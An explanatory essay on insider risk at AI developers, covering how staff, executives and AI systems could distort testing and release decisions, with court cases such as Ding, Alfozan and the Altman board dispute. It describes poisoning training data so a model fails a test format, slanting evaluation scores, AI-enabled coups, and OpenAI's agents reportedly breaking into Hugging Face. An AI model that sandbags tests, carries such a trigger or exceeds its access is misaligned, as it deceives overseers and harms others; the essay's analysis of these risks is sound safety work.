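# Insider threats at AI developers: how staff, leaders and AI systems can distort security and release decisions

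## Who counts as an insider and which decisions an insider can reach

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind train large AI models, sell access to them and use them for their own work. A trained model is in practice a set of numbers, called model weights, that determine how it behaves, so anyone who copies the weights has the model. The most capable models could help people make weapons or break into computer networks, so the companies test them for dangerous abilities, guard the weights, and decide who may use each model and when. All of this work depends on people with authorised access, who can use that access to do harm. The obvious harm is theft, but they can also cause bad decisions by slanting a test result, underfunding a safeguard or pushing a release through.

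Writers on insider threats disagree about which insiders to worry about most. Some point to spies and thieves on the staff, others to executives, and others to the AI systems now used inside the companies. Still others warn that controls against insiders can do more damage than the insiders do.

### Who is an insider

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo, Stix and colleagues (2026) quote the US government's 2012 definition of an insider threat, which covers any danger that people with authorised access will use it, "wittingly or unwittingly", to damage American security. They reduce this definition to two elements, authorised access and an action that can cause damage, and leave out intent.

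*Defining Insider Threats*, from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), defines an insider as anyone who has or once had authorised access to, or knowledge of, an organisation's resources. Any organisation can use this definition, which covers contractors, vendors and visiting repair workers.

Britain's National Protective Security Authority (NPSA) used to define an insider as someone who exploits their access or intends to. In May 2023 it widened the definition to anyone who has or once had authorised access or knowledge. It defines insider risk as the likelihood and impact of harm from what insiders do or fail to do, and reserves "insider threat" for insiders who intend to cause harm or are likely to. NPSA said it made the change because its research had traced harm to honest mistakes as well as malice, and because people had been using "insider" for both the whole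 workforce and the few who are dangerous.

Martin and Mercer (2025), in *I'm Sorry Dave*, keep the older definition of an insider as a person who betrays trust by behaving in potentially harmful ways. They point out that under NPSA's new wording, literally everyone is an insider.

For AI developers, a broad sense of insider risk that includes unintentional harm works better. A tester who sincerely believes that a weak test is good enough has betrayed nobody, but the decision based on that test still goes wrong. An insider is best understood as a person or AI system with authorised access to an organisation's systems, information or decisions. Official definitions mostly refer to persons, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) already uses the word for AI systems too. Insider risk is the chance that an insider will cause harm through that access, knowingly or not.

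Even the broad official definitions, applied literally, could miss an executive who releases a model too early. CISA and NPSA both define the threat in terms of harm to the organisation, but an early release may benefit the organisation considerably, at least for a few quarters, while harming people outside it.

Insiders can be grouped by motive. A compromised insider serves someone who has recruited, bribed, blackmailed or tricked them. A deceptive insider hides a purpose of their own from the employer; NPSA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Digital Learning* includes the case of people who try to join an organisation to damage it. A self-interested insider stands to gain money, career advancement or power from a decision that is worse for safety or security. An unwitting insider means no harm, and CISA separates negligence (knowing the rule and ignoring it) from accident.

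The official lists cover the self-interested insider least well. NPSA has a category for "process corruption", but describes it as most often fraud, such as embezzlement. An employee whose shares will jump on launch day may be able to profit just by arguing, within the rules, for an earlier date.

One person can fit several of these categories at once. An engineer who types a password into a foreign agency's fake login page is both compromised and unwitting. A manager who hides a bad test result to protect a bonus is self-interested and deceptive, and if a rival finds out and threatens to expose him, he is also compromised. Colleagues see only the person's actions, which may look the same in every case.

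### How a developer reaches a release decision

A release decision is a developer's decision to let a model be used, first by its own staff and then by outsiders. Many developers publish a safety framework for these decisions, which sets out which test results require which safeguards. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by a non-profit that tests AI models, compares twelve of these frameworks. All twelve developers included deployment safeguards and some form of accountability. Nine defined the capability levels that call for new protection, and nine set conditions for halting a deployment. Only seven stated an intention to draw out a model's full abilities when testing it.

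Anthropic's policy is a useful one to follow through, since it names who signs. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026. The policy is voluntary, and the process runs roughly like this:

1. Staff test the model. They measure dangerous capabilities and look for signs that the model pursues aims nobody intended, adding outside tests where appropriate.
2. They judge whether it has crossed a threshold. There are four, covering known chemical and biological weapons, novel ones, AI systems in a position to commit sabotage, and the automation of research. Anthropic will treat the last as crossed if, for example, its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The company concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which tests will settle such questions.
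3. They choose safeguards and security measures, such as filters on dangerous requests, limits on access and protection for the weights. Many of the goals that steer this spending sit in a separate "roadmap", and Anthropic describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.
4. The company approves internal use, meaning use by its own staff and systems. A designated employee, the Responsible Scaling Officer, approves relevant development and deployment decisions. Publication can come later: Anthropic allows itself 30 days to publish an analysis once it determines that a model already in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds.
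5. The company approves public release. Experts draft a Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the final determination on whether the assessment is adequate and what the company will deploy. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body.
6. Monitoring continues. Anthropic publishes a new Risk Report every three to six months, investigates staff complaints, and commissions a roughly annual outside review of whether it followed its own procedures. That review does not cover whether the decisions were good ones.

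As an exception at the fifth step, the board and the Trust must both approve the report if the case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that rivals' models create much of the risk anyway.

OpenAI divides the work similarly. According to its *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of internal safety leaders can recommend approval, further testing or stronger protection, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) adds that a model must pass one safety review to move from research to internal use and another to move from there to outside customers. Some details may change, because OpenAI announced in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework (The Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). At both companies, executives decide after specialists have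 made their assessment, and directors mostly observe.

### Five ways to bend the decision

An insider can falsify or withhold evidence, so that the people deciding don't know what the tests found. An insider can also alter the model so that properly run tests give a misleading answer, or slant the advice by writing a summary whose numbers are all correct but leaving the worrying ones to an appendix. Someone with more influence can weaken the rule so that the same evidence no longer requires the same safeguard. Someone with enough authority can override the process and release the model against the evidence, the advice and the rule.

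Weakening the rule is the hardest of these to recognise, because companies also change their rules for good reasons. In May 2025, according to its change log, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard by amending a footnote. The old footnote explicitly excluded only highly sophisticated, state-compromised insiders from the threats the standard covers. The new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic published the change and called it minor, and the log contains no sign of an improper motive. The company may simply have been more candid about what it could defend against.

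A much larger change came in February 2026. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first version of the policy, Anthropic had committed to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In the rewritten policy, Anthropic separates what it will do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and states that it cannot commit to the second part unilaterally. It argues that if careful developers stop while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. This is a serious argument, but a self-interested insider would also make it, and an outsider cannot tell from the policy's wording whether self-interest shaped the decision.

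Security specialists would call stealing a model a breach of confidentiality and altering one a breach of integrity. After a theft, the developer's test results still hold because its model has not changed, but it no longer controls who uses the model or with what safeguards. After tampering, the developer may still hold the only copy, but it is now wrong about what that copy does. A thief needs enough access to read the weights and copy them out of the developer's systems, while a saboteur needs to be able to change the weights, or the data or code that produces them. A developer cannot recall a stolen copy, but if it discovers tampering, it can go back to a clean earlier version, provided it has one.

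### An invented release

Suppose a company called Larkfield has finished a model named Heron. The company's framework includes a test of 40 tasks in planning laboratory work with dangerous pathogens. If Heron solves 20 or more, Larkfield must add expensive safeguards before anyone uses it.

An engineer on the training team has money troubles, and a stranger has offered to solve them. She could copy the weights, which would leave the test score untouched. Or she could slip examples into the training data that teach Heron to fail whenever a question arrives in the test's particular format. Heron would then score badly on a test that her colleagues ran in good faith, and everyone after her in the process would reason correctly from a false result. (Whether a real engineer could do this unnoticed is a separate question, and a disputed one.)

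The test lead can change the score without changing the model. Suppose Heron solves a typical task on one attempt in five. If he allows one attempt per task, it will solve about 8 of the 40, well under the threshold. If he allows ten independent attempts and counts any success, the chance of solving a given task is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%, and the score rises to about 36. Both figures are accurate. Which one better reflects the danger depends on whether a real attacker could tell a good attempt from nine bad ones, and how much each failure would hurt him. So the test lead can choose the lower figure and defend it as professional judgement, whether he has a bonus that depends on the launch or has run out of time.

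A developer can test a model too weakly without acting in bad faith, and something like this has happened at Anthropic. In an October 2024 review of its first year under its policy, the company reported that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, such as "best-of-N", which means taking several attempts and keeping the best. Leaving out such techniques can easily lower a model's score. Anthropic had disclosed the limitation internally and thought it unlikely that it had substantially underestimated its models.

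Now suppose the test lead honestly reports 36. Larkfield's chief executive could still distort the decision in other ways. Months earlier, he could have cut the security budget, so that the required safeguards aren't ready and the delay looks intolerable. He could let staff start using Heron at once, arguing that internal use isn't really a release. He could ask the board to raise the line from 20 tasks to 38. Or he could read the report, disagree with it and approve the launch.

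Anthropic's rules would make it harder, at least on paper, for a CEO to override a decision. The board must approve changes to the policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer shares the final determination with the CEO, at least 200 employees receive the unredacted Risk Report, and staff can report violations anonymously. Other people would therefore know about an override, whereas a few lines of training data added by an engineer might go unnoticed. Anthropic also recommends that, once AI can automate research, developers restrict the power of insiders, "up to and including the company's CEO", to get around the rules on using models internally. It recommends this for the whole industry and does not promise to do it alone.

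Theft can change a release decision even if nobody at Larkfield tampers with anything. A company that expects its weights to be stolen might rush the release to earn what it can before a copy appears, hold the model back until security improves, or restrict access to a few people. The rush is conjecture, but OpenAI's handling of a model called Astra is a partial parallel to the other two responses. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI could not rule out in August 2026 that Astra had reached the highest level of cyber capability in its framework. It strengthened the protection and encryption of the weights, restricted network and tool access, and paused any work on Astra that did not meet the new standard. OpenAI was also worried about what the model itself might do, so fear of theft explains only part of the pause.

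## The case for worrying most about spies and thieves on the staff

The counter-intelligence view of insider risk starts with the value of what insiders could steal. OpenAI and Anthropic may each seek a valuation above $1 trillion when they go public, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried in October 2026. Phil Venables, a former chief information security officer of Google Cloud, told the Journal that concentrating so much value in a handful of companies makes them bigger targets, and that the cost of training a large model makes it more worth stealing. A rival that obtains a stolen copy of the weights avoids that cost, and one that gets only the chip designs or a list of failed experiments still saves part of it.

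The companies have also hired thousands of people in a short time. Aviv Nahum, whose start-up Above Security sells software for detecting insider risk, asked in the same report whether their ability to manage that risk has grown at the same pace. The usual method, he said, is to verify who someone is and then trust what they do afterwards, which can miss a person who turns later. (Venables has invested in Nahum's company, and both men do better when AI developers worry about spies. They may still be right.)

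Staff often move between competitors, and it is hard to say where an engineer's know-how ends and his old employer's property begins. Apple and OpenAI are now accusing each other of crossing that line. *Apple Says Ex-VP Stole Files To Build OpenAI Hardware* (Clough, 2026) reports Apple's claim that a former employee downloaded tens of thousands of files as he left to found io, a hardware start-up that OpenAI later acquired. Apple says it has identified 481 stolen trade secrets. *OpenAI accuses Apple of stealing trade secrets, obstructing suppliers* (WAM, 2026) reports that OpenAI, in reply, accuses a man who spent six months there before returning to Apple of sending dozens of prototype documents to his personal phone numbers. These are allegations in a lawsuit, and they concern hardware more than AI models, but they suggest how easily departing staff can take files with them.

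At least one government has recruited an insider at an American technology company. In 2022 a US court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia and sentenced him to 42 months in prison. Prosecutors said he had passed on private information about users linked to critics of the kingdom in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars. More recently, the US Department of Justice's *Silicon Valley Engineers Charged With Stealing Trade Secrets From Leading Tech Companies* announced that a grand jury had indicted three engineers on charges of conspiring to steal secrets from Google and other firms. Prosecutors allege that they moved confidential data to unauthorised locations, including Iran. A government willing to pay for details of a few dissidents' accounts would presumably pay more for technology it expects to matter in war.

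This argument doesn't assume that AI staff are less honest than other people. With enough employees, enough money on offer and several interested governments, even a very low rate of disloyalty could produce a spy or thief. The argument also holds that such a theft would be severe, because a thief who has the weights can ignore the developer's safeguards. On this view, a company could test its model honestly, choose the right safeguards and delay the release until they were ready, and one engineer who copied the weights could still undo the benefits of those precautions.

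### Linwei Ding at Google

The strongest evidence for this view is the case of Linwei Ding, a former Google software engineer. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted him of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets for stealing thousands of pages of confidential material about the company's AI technology.

The case became public in March 2024, when prosecutors accused Ding of taking the technology while secretly working with two companies based in China (Tucker, 2024, *Former Google engineer charged with stealing AI trade secrets for Chinese firms*). According to the indictment, he mostly took the design of Google's AI data centres: the chips, the software that lets them communicate, and the software that makes thousands of them work as one supercomputer. He did not take a trained model, though a company with those designs would find it easier to train one.

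According to the indictment, from May 2022 to May 2023 Ding copied text from Google's files into the Notes application on his company laptop, converted the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to a personal cloud account. Later that year, prosecutors said, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the door of a Google building, so that Ding appeared to be at work in America while he was in China.

Google caught him in two stages. In December 2023 it noticed an upload he had made from China, and he told an investigator that he only wanted a record of his own work. A few weeks later the company learned that he had presented himself at an investor conference in Beijing as the head of a start-up. Google searched his past network activity only after learning this, and found a year of earlier uploads. The FBI searched his home in January 2024 and seized his devices. It then used another warrant to search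 personal accounts that held more than 500 confidential files, according to NC Lawyers Weekly's *Software engineer charged in AI tech theft* (2024).

Prosecutors first charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft and later added charges of economic espionage, which means stealing a trade secret while intending or knowing that the theft will benefit a foreign government. As evidence of that intent, the US Department of Justice cited Ding's application to a Chinese talent programme, in which he wrote that his company's product would help bring China's computing infrastructure up to the international level. Each espionage count carries up to 15 years in prison and each theft count up to 10. The October report in Mint mentions the conviction but no sentence.

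A court found that Ding stole the files and did so to benefit China. It did not have to decide whether Beijing had recruited him, because the offence doesn't require a recruiter. He was trying to become the chief executive of a company built on what he took, so he was also a self-interested insider with an ordinary commercial motive.

### xAI's claims about Xuechen Li

Elon Musk's company xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, accusing him of taking confidential material when he left for a job at OpenAI. It sued OpenAI separately.

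In June 2026 a federal judge in San Francisco dismissed xAI's trade secret case against OpenAI. She said xAI had not shown that OpenAI induced Li to steal anything, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). xAI had already rewritten its complaint once. Law360's *Judge Tosses XAI Trade Secret Case Against OpenAI* reports that the judge did not let xAI try again, because it still had not plausibly alleged that OpenAI knowingly obtained or used confidential information from former xAI employees.

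At this stage, a judge deciding whether to dismiss a case considers whether the plaintiff's allegations, if true, would amount to a valid claim. The June ruling therefore did not decide whether Li took any files, which is a question for xAI's suit against Li himself.

The result is slightly awkward for the counter-intelligence view. People who worry about spies tend to imagine a handler or a buyer, and xAI had two chances to describe one. If an engineer took files without being asked, perhaps because he thought of them as his own work, the company would lose the same secrets, but training staff to recognise recruiters would not stop him.

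### Abdulrahman Alfozan at OpenAI

Around 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in an executive conference room in San Francisco. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into a USB port behind the television about two days earlier. Its contents were encrypted. Executives used the room to discuss research, product plans and dealings with governments.

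OpenAI said it used its own models to work out what the device was and where it came from. It then installed a camera, according to a CNBC account relayed in Dnews' *OpenAI* (2026). On 5 October, prosecutors say, footage showed engineer Abdulrahman Alfozan entering the room and looking behind the television. Help Net Security's *OpenAI engineer arrested for allegedly trying to eavesdrop on executive meetings* (2026) reports that he left a bag unattended in another room the same day. Security staff opened it and found his wallet, identity card and a similar second recorder. The FBI arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him.

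Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen and US permanent resident, had worked at OpenAI since July 2025. Prosecutors have charged him with one offence, using or trying to use a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. They have not charged him with espionage or stealing trade secrets. He pleaded not guilty on 6 November, according to ITHome's *OpenAI 窃听案进入抗辩阶段*, citing the Wall Street Journal. The claims about his conduct below are allegations unless he or his lawyers have confirmed them.

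In prosecutors' account, Alfozan relied heavily on OpenAI's own software to prepare. CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices* reports their claim that he used a workplace productivity tool to ask about building addresses, meeting-room calendars and the whereabouts of "leadership and exec". Antena 3's *Un inginer saudit de la OpenAI a înregistrat în secret ședințele companiei*, citing the Financial Times, identifies the tool as OpenAI's Codex. Prosecutors say he repeatedly asked it about the company's meetings with the Saudi communications ministry and with Humain, an AI company backed by the Saudi sovereign wealth fund. When ministry officials visited OpenAI on 9 September, he allegedly tried to find out what had been said, including in colleagues' messages.

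If that is accurate, he didn't need to break into anything to plan the recording. An engineer could use a search tool with wide access to company information to find answers he would once have had to get from several colleagues, one of whom might have wondered why he was asking.

Prosecutors also cite a chatbot account associated with his wife. They say someone used it between 24 and 30 September to ask how to build, install, disguise and remotely operate an audio recorder. Some prompts contained details that matched the device behind the television.

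#### The Saudi contacts

In October prosecutors told the court that Alfozan had been in frequent contact over WhatsApp with a member of the Saudi royal family, whom they did not name. According to Hindustan Times' *Arrested OpenAI engineer was in touch with a member of Saudi royal* (2026), this person repeatedly tried to recruit him for a Saudi AI initiative and asked when he would leave OpenAI. He replied that he would not leave until his stock vested. Dnews points out that prosecutors did not claim in the filing that the royal told him to plant the device or steal information.

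Alfozan also held a one-way ticket to Saudi Arabia for 12 October. Metz and Mekelburg report in *OpenAI staffer accused of planting recording device in office denied bail* that the Saudi consulate offered to pay his entire bond, an offer that the magistrate judge, Alex Tse, likened to a blank cheque. Tse refused bail on 19 October because he thought Alfozan might flee.

In a filing of 23 November, prosecutors said they had found hundreds of audio files on his personal computer, including dozens of recordings of OpenAI meetings or conversations from throughout September, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-OpenAI engineer likely captured secrets on hidden bug, US says* (2026). They said many of these recordings involved what may be trade secrets. He had allegedly kept AI-generated transcripts of some, sorted the files by date and subject, and uploaded at least a few to Dropbox. Prosecutors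 said they also found a photograph of a confidential term sheet for a partnership between OpenAI and another company.

Antena 3 reports a total of more than 160 hours of recordings, including at least one meeting between OpenAI and a foreign government. A recorder left in a room for two days could have captured at most 48 hours. If the dates and the total are both right, most of the audio must have come from another device or an earlier occasion, so OpenAI's staff found the recorder near the end of the operation.

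#### The defence, and where the case stands

Alfozan's lawyers deny that he was working for Saudi Arabia. They say he has no special or covert ties to its government and gave investigators access to his phone, and they describe him as an overly curious tinkerer with no malicious intent. They have also offered explanations for some of the more suspicious details. They say that his wife left the country because immigration rules did not let her stay, that the military officer who booked her flight is a relative by marriage, and that the electronics at his home monitor heat, water use and the cat's litter box.

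The tinkerer account may explain why he owned recorders, but it does not so easily explain a catalogue of transcribed meetings, if prosecutors can prove that one exists. Even proof that he made the recordings would not show whom he made them for. In mid-November prosecutors told the court that they were "not aware of any" evidence that he had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted as a foreign agent. A few days later one of them said that investigators had certainly found trade-secret material on his computer. These statements are compatible, since he could have had such material without stealing it, but the government's position has been shifting as it works through the files.

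On 24 November Tse ordered Alfozan's release on a $1 million bond, with an ankle monitor and a curfew. The Times of Israel's *US judge orders release of Saudi engineer suspected of bugging OpenAI HQ* quotes Tse as saying, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now." Prosecutors have since asked a judge to return Alfozan to custody, citing extensive ties to Saudi Arabia, KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) reports. The trial is set for 20 January 2027, though the defence plans to ask for more time (Constantin, 2026, *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial*).

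### How outsiders approach staff

OpenAI was training its employees to expect approaches from spies before anyone found the recorder. People familiar with the sessions described one scenario to the Wall Street Journal. A stranger with a child befriends an OpenAI employee at a San Francisco playground and keeps turning up, and their conversations gradually turn to work.

Company leaders have also warned that outsiders might offer employees money, eavesdrop on them in cafés or try to seduce them. Trainers illustrate the risk of seduction with a story about an American diplomat in Russia. A foreign service sent a blonde woman to his hotel room with champagne, and when he turned her away, it sent a red-haired woman and then a young man. Anthropic and Google have given their staff similar warnings, according to Mint.

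Other advice is more mundane. OpenAI tells people not to wear its logo outside the office and to use privacy screens on public transport. It also tells them to wipe whiteboards after use, in case someone has compromised the kitchen or cleaning staff. The company repeats these reminders on Slack, its internal messaging service, and has a security team with experience of insider risk.

The playground and the hotel room are teaching examples, not evidence of how often such things happen. The approaches in the court cases look different. Prosecutors say the Saudi royal simply kept offering Alfozan a job. A Chinese start-up also offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, but according to the indictment the offer came in June 2022, some weeks after he had begun copying files. xAI's complaint about Li also concerns a man changing employers. Recruiters contact engineers all the time in Silicon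 Valley, so hardly anyone there would find offers like these sinister.

Friendship and seduction may work without leading to a prosecution. A person who quietly gives information to someone he loves or fears may never come to a prosecutor's attention, whereas a man who uploads hundreds of files leaves a trail. Still, much of the training prepares employees to resist a stranger. In the cases that have reached court, the accusers say the employee himself took the decisive step, and a colleague who wiped every whiteboard would not have stopped him. A routine check of the room uncovered the recorder at OpenAI, according to Antena 3.

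### How many spies there might be

Jacob Coxon, a researcher at OpenAI and then at Anthropic until he resigned in September 2026, said on a podcast with the entrepreneur Patrick Bet-David that he was "90% sure" Chinese spies are inside both companies. According to NDTV's *China Already Has Spies At Anthropic And OpenAI*, he reasoned that the AI developers hired talent from around the world quickly and vetted it far less than defence contractors do. He named no spy and described no incident. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI employee arrested over alleged planting of listening device*, which mentions the allegation without naming him, notes that the researcher provided no evidence for it.

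Coxon's experience deserves some weight, since he has seen from the inside how both companies treat new staff. But weak vetting is evidence that a spy could get in, and he claimed that spies already have. The probability that they have depends heavily on how likely each employee is to be a spy. If the companies have 10,000 employees between them, and each independently has a 1 in 4,300 chance of working for Chinese intelligence, the chance that at least one of them does is 1 − (1 − 1/4,300)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. If the individual chance is ten times smaller, the result falls to about 21%. Nobody outside an intelligence service can know which figure is closer, and Coxon has not said how he would know.

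The same arithmetic makes his estimate less alarming than it sounds. At 1 in 4,300, a group of 10,000 people would include between two and three spies on average. Whether they could steal a model "at any time", as the NDTV report says, depends on where they work. A spy on the sales team could report on customers for years without ever having access to the weights.

Randy Watt, whose consulting firm assesses threats for companies, told the Wall Street Journal that catching one person means there are half a dozen more. He may have good professional grounds for this, but he gave no data. Applied to the Alfozan case, his rule would imply six hidden spies even if a jury decides that Alfozan isn't one. Some officials and commentators move directly from such estimates to proposing limits on hiring foreign nationals, which would have large drawbacks.

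### Learning of a decision and changing one

The evidence so far suggests that the spies and thieves were after information. None of these cases involves an insider who altered a model, a test result or a release decision. Ding copied designs that Google went on using. Even by xAI's account, Li took information and did not change the company's models. Alfozan allegedly recorded meetings he had no right to attend, in which other people were making decisions. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

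Stolen information can still distort a later decision. If the other side in a negotiation has heard OpenAI's executives discuss the least they would accept, it can hold out for exactly that, and OpenAI will believe the deal is fair. The alleged recording of a meeting with a foreign government and the photographed term sheet are the kind of material that would make this possible, though prosecutors have not said that anyone used them. Watt also raised the possibility that intruders look for personal secrets to use as blackmail. If a hidden recorder let someone blackmail an executive with the authority to approve a release, that executive would become a compromised insider, and the harm would be much worse than the loss of trade secrets.

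Theft also affects decisions by increasing competition. Anthropic's argument against pausing unilaterally grows stronger as less careful rivals catch up. If stolen designs help a rival catch up by six months, managers at the company that lost them will feel more pressure to release. They might then cut a test short for reasons that seem sound to them, without knowing that theft added to the pressure.

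This is the best reply to the view that spies are a problem only for the companies' shareholders. But it relies on several steps that the court cases don't establish, and the cases are a skewed sample. Theft of trade secrets and secret recording are crimes, so victims report them and prosecutors can charge them. A manager who leaves a worrying number out of a summary, or an executive who underfunds the security team, may well have broken no law, in which case no indictment will describe how it was done.

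## The case for worrying most about the people in charge

Some writers see leaders as the insiders who could do the most damage at an AI developer, because a chief executive can often make a release decision directly, while an engineer who wants to slant one has to deceive or bypass somebody. The criminal cases so far, however, concern employees.

*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026), a study of how attackers might tamper with AI models, explains why executives face weaker constraints than other staff. Senior leaders can often override security controls. They can explain unusual access as a business need, and they may influence the internal reviews that are supposed to catch them. At Larkfield, the invented company, an engineer who asked for a copy of the weights of its model, Heron, on a Sunday night would have to explain why. If the chief executive asked, the person on duty would probably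 assume he had a business reason, such as impressing an investor.

Banerjee and Aarne mainly fear that an executive would secretly train a model to serve him personally. They expect the temptation to be greatest if a company's technology leaps ahead, because its leaders could then use the model to influence politicians and the public before anyone had made rules for it. But an executive's advantages would help just as much with more ordinary misconduct, such as hiding a bad test result from the board.

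Banerjee and Aarne cite Theranos, Enron and Volkswagen as precedents. Volkswagen is the closest parallel. Its diesel cars carried software that recognised an emissions test and cleaned up the exhaust during the test, much as Larkfield's engineer could train Heron to fail a test of dangerous abilities. All three examples ended in scandal, though, so they don't show how often powerful executives deceive people. Banerjee and Aarne argue for watching leaders mostly because of how much harm one could do. They rank foreign states as the most likely attackers and insiders at every level as moderately likely, and they warn that junior researchers handle the training data directly and attract less notice than executives.

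Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) make a broader argument in *AI-Enabled Coups*. They point out that anyone seizing power has always needed soldiers to follow orders and officials to keep the state running, and that a coup fails if enough of them refuse. AI systems that could do this work would let a small group seize power without them. The danger grows if the systems are loyal to an institution's leaders, openly or secretly, or if only a few people can use the most powerful ones. The heads of AI companies are among the people they worry about.

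A chief executive who wants to release a model despite evidence against releasing it needs staff to prepare the launch, and any of them could refuse, resign or call a journalist. As AI systems take over more of the company's work, the executive will need fewer of these people. This is a forecast about more capable systems, and no company's leader can yet do without the staff.

OpenAI's founders say they worried about concentrated control from the start. Sam Altman, its chief executive, testified in May 2026 that he and his co-founders did not want one person to be in charge of artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at all kinds of tasks). They once asked Elon Musk what would happen to OpenAI if he controlled it and then died. Gold and Delouya (2026) report in *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI* that, by Altman's account, Musk said he hadn't thought about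 it much and might pass it to his children. When Altman testified, he and Musk were on opposite sides of a lawsuit, and each side accused the other of wanting control.

### Sam Altman and the OpenAI board

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board removed Altman, alleging that he "was not consistently candid" with it. Most of the staff threatened to leave, and Microsoft, a major investor, intervened. Within five days OpenAI had agreed to reinstate him, with a largely new board.

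OpenAI's old board gave no examples of the behavior it objected to when it removed Sam Altman. Helen Toner, one of the directors who voted against him, gave some on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, so directors could not know how well those processes worked or what might need to change. She also said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

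More evidence emerged in Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused OpenAI and its leaders of betraying the company's non-profit mission. Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and a director in 2023, testified that he had spent about a year gathering evidence of what he called a "consistent pattern of lying" by Altman. According to CNA's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof*, he wrote the resulting 52-page document at the board's request. He also confirmed that Altman had set executives against one another.

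Sutskever is an awkward witness for both sides. He helped to remove Altman, then regretted it and voted to bring him back. He now runs a rival company, which might give him a reason to damage OpenAI, but he told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $7 billion, which gives him a much stronger reason not to damage it.

The testimony most relevant to a release decision came from Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. She said in a sworn deposition that Altman had told her, incorrectly, that the company's lawyers had cleared one model to skip the internal safety board's pre-release review. When a lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no", according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, who relays courtroom reporting by The Verge.

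If Murati is right, a chief executive tried to get a model past a safety check by misreporting legal advice to the executive responsible for the technology. He would not have needed to tamper with the model or its test results. But her evidence doesn't establish that the model was dangerous or that Altman knew his statement was false, since people do misremember what lawyers tell them. Murati also now runs a competing AI company.

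When Altman testified, Musk's lawyer asked him whether he was completely trustworthy and put the former directors' accusations to him. Gold and Delouya report that Altman mostly asked the lawyer to direct him to specific testimony or said he was unaware of the accusations. Altman called his removal an "incredible betrayal".

The main finding against this view comes from the law firm WilmerHale, which OpenAI's new board hired to investigate Altman's removal. WilmerHale examined more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people, including members of the old board, and OpenAI published a summary of the firm's conclusions in March 2024. WilmerHale concluded that the removal resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, security or the pace of development. It also found that the old board had acted within its discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not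 require it to remove him.

WilmerHale's finding about why the board acted can be reconciled with Toner's account, because a director can stop trusting what a chief executive says about safety processes without believing that any particular product is unsafe. The finding also doesn't settle whether each of Altman's statements was true. WilmerHale's investigators saw far more of the record than any outsider has. But they worked for a board that had taken office as part of Altman's return, and OpenAI did not publish their full report, so outsiders can't check how they dealt with the specific accusations.

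The trial didn't settle whether Altman was honest with his board, either. The jury rejected Musk's suit, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*, but the suit was about OpenAI's charitable mission and its move towards profit. The judge had told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", according to the Associated Press' *Worries about AI’s risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026).

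### Years of warnings about security

A leader can weaken security without lying, by deciding every quarter that it has to wait.

In November 2026 Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that OpenAI employees had been raising concerns about security since before the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022. Five people familiar with the matter said staff had taken these concerns to top leaders and the board. Some concluded that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security. In 2023 one researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, titled an internal memo "OpenAI is China's leading AI lab".

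One complaint was that OpenAI kept most of its code in a single repository, so anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. The repository was dense and confusing, which may once have protected it, but AI agents can now search that much material. Another was that employees modified internal tools, including the sealed-off environments where researchers test new models, and the company did not always check the changes for security problems.

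OpenAI disputes much of this picture. It told Reuters that it invests heavily in protection against insiders, criminals and foreign states, and that it keeps much of its most sensitive work, including the model weights, outside the shared repository. It says it now reviews its internal tools regularly. According to one of Reuters' sources, the executive in charge of a new security effort reassigned a quarter of the company's production engineers to it in August 2026. This large commitment came only after OpenAI's own agents had broken into another company, Hugging Face, in July.

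The staff's complaints have some outside support. A security firm, Hacktron AI, said three of its researchers broke into several OpenAI employees' ChatGPT accounts in July 2026 and used them to reach internal systems, including the shared repository. OpenAI thanked the researchers and said it had taken steps to prevent similar attacks.

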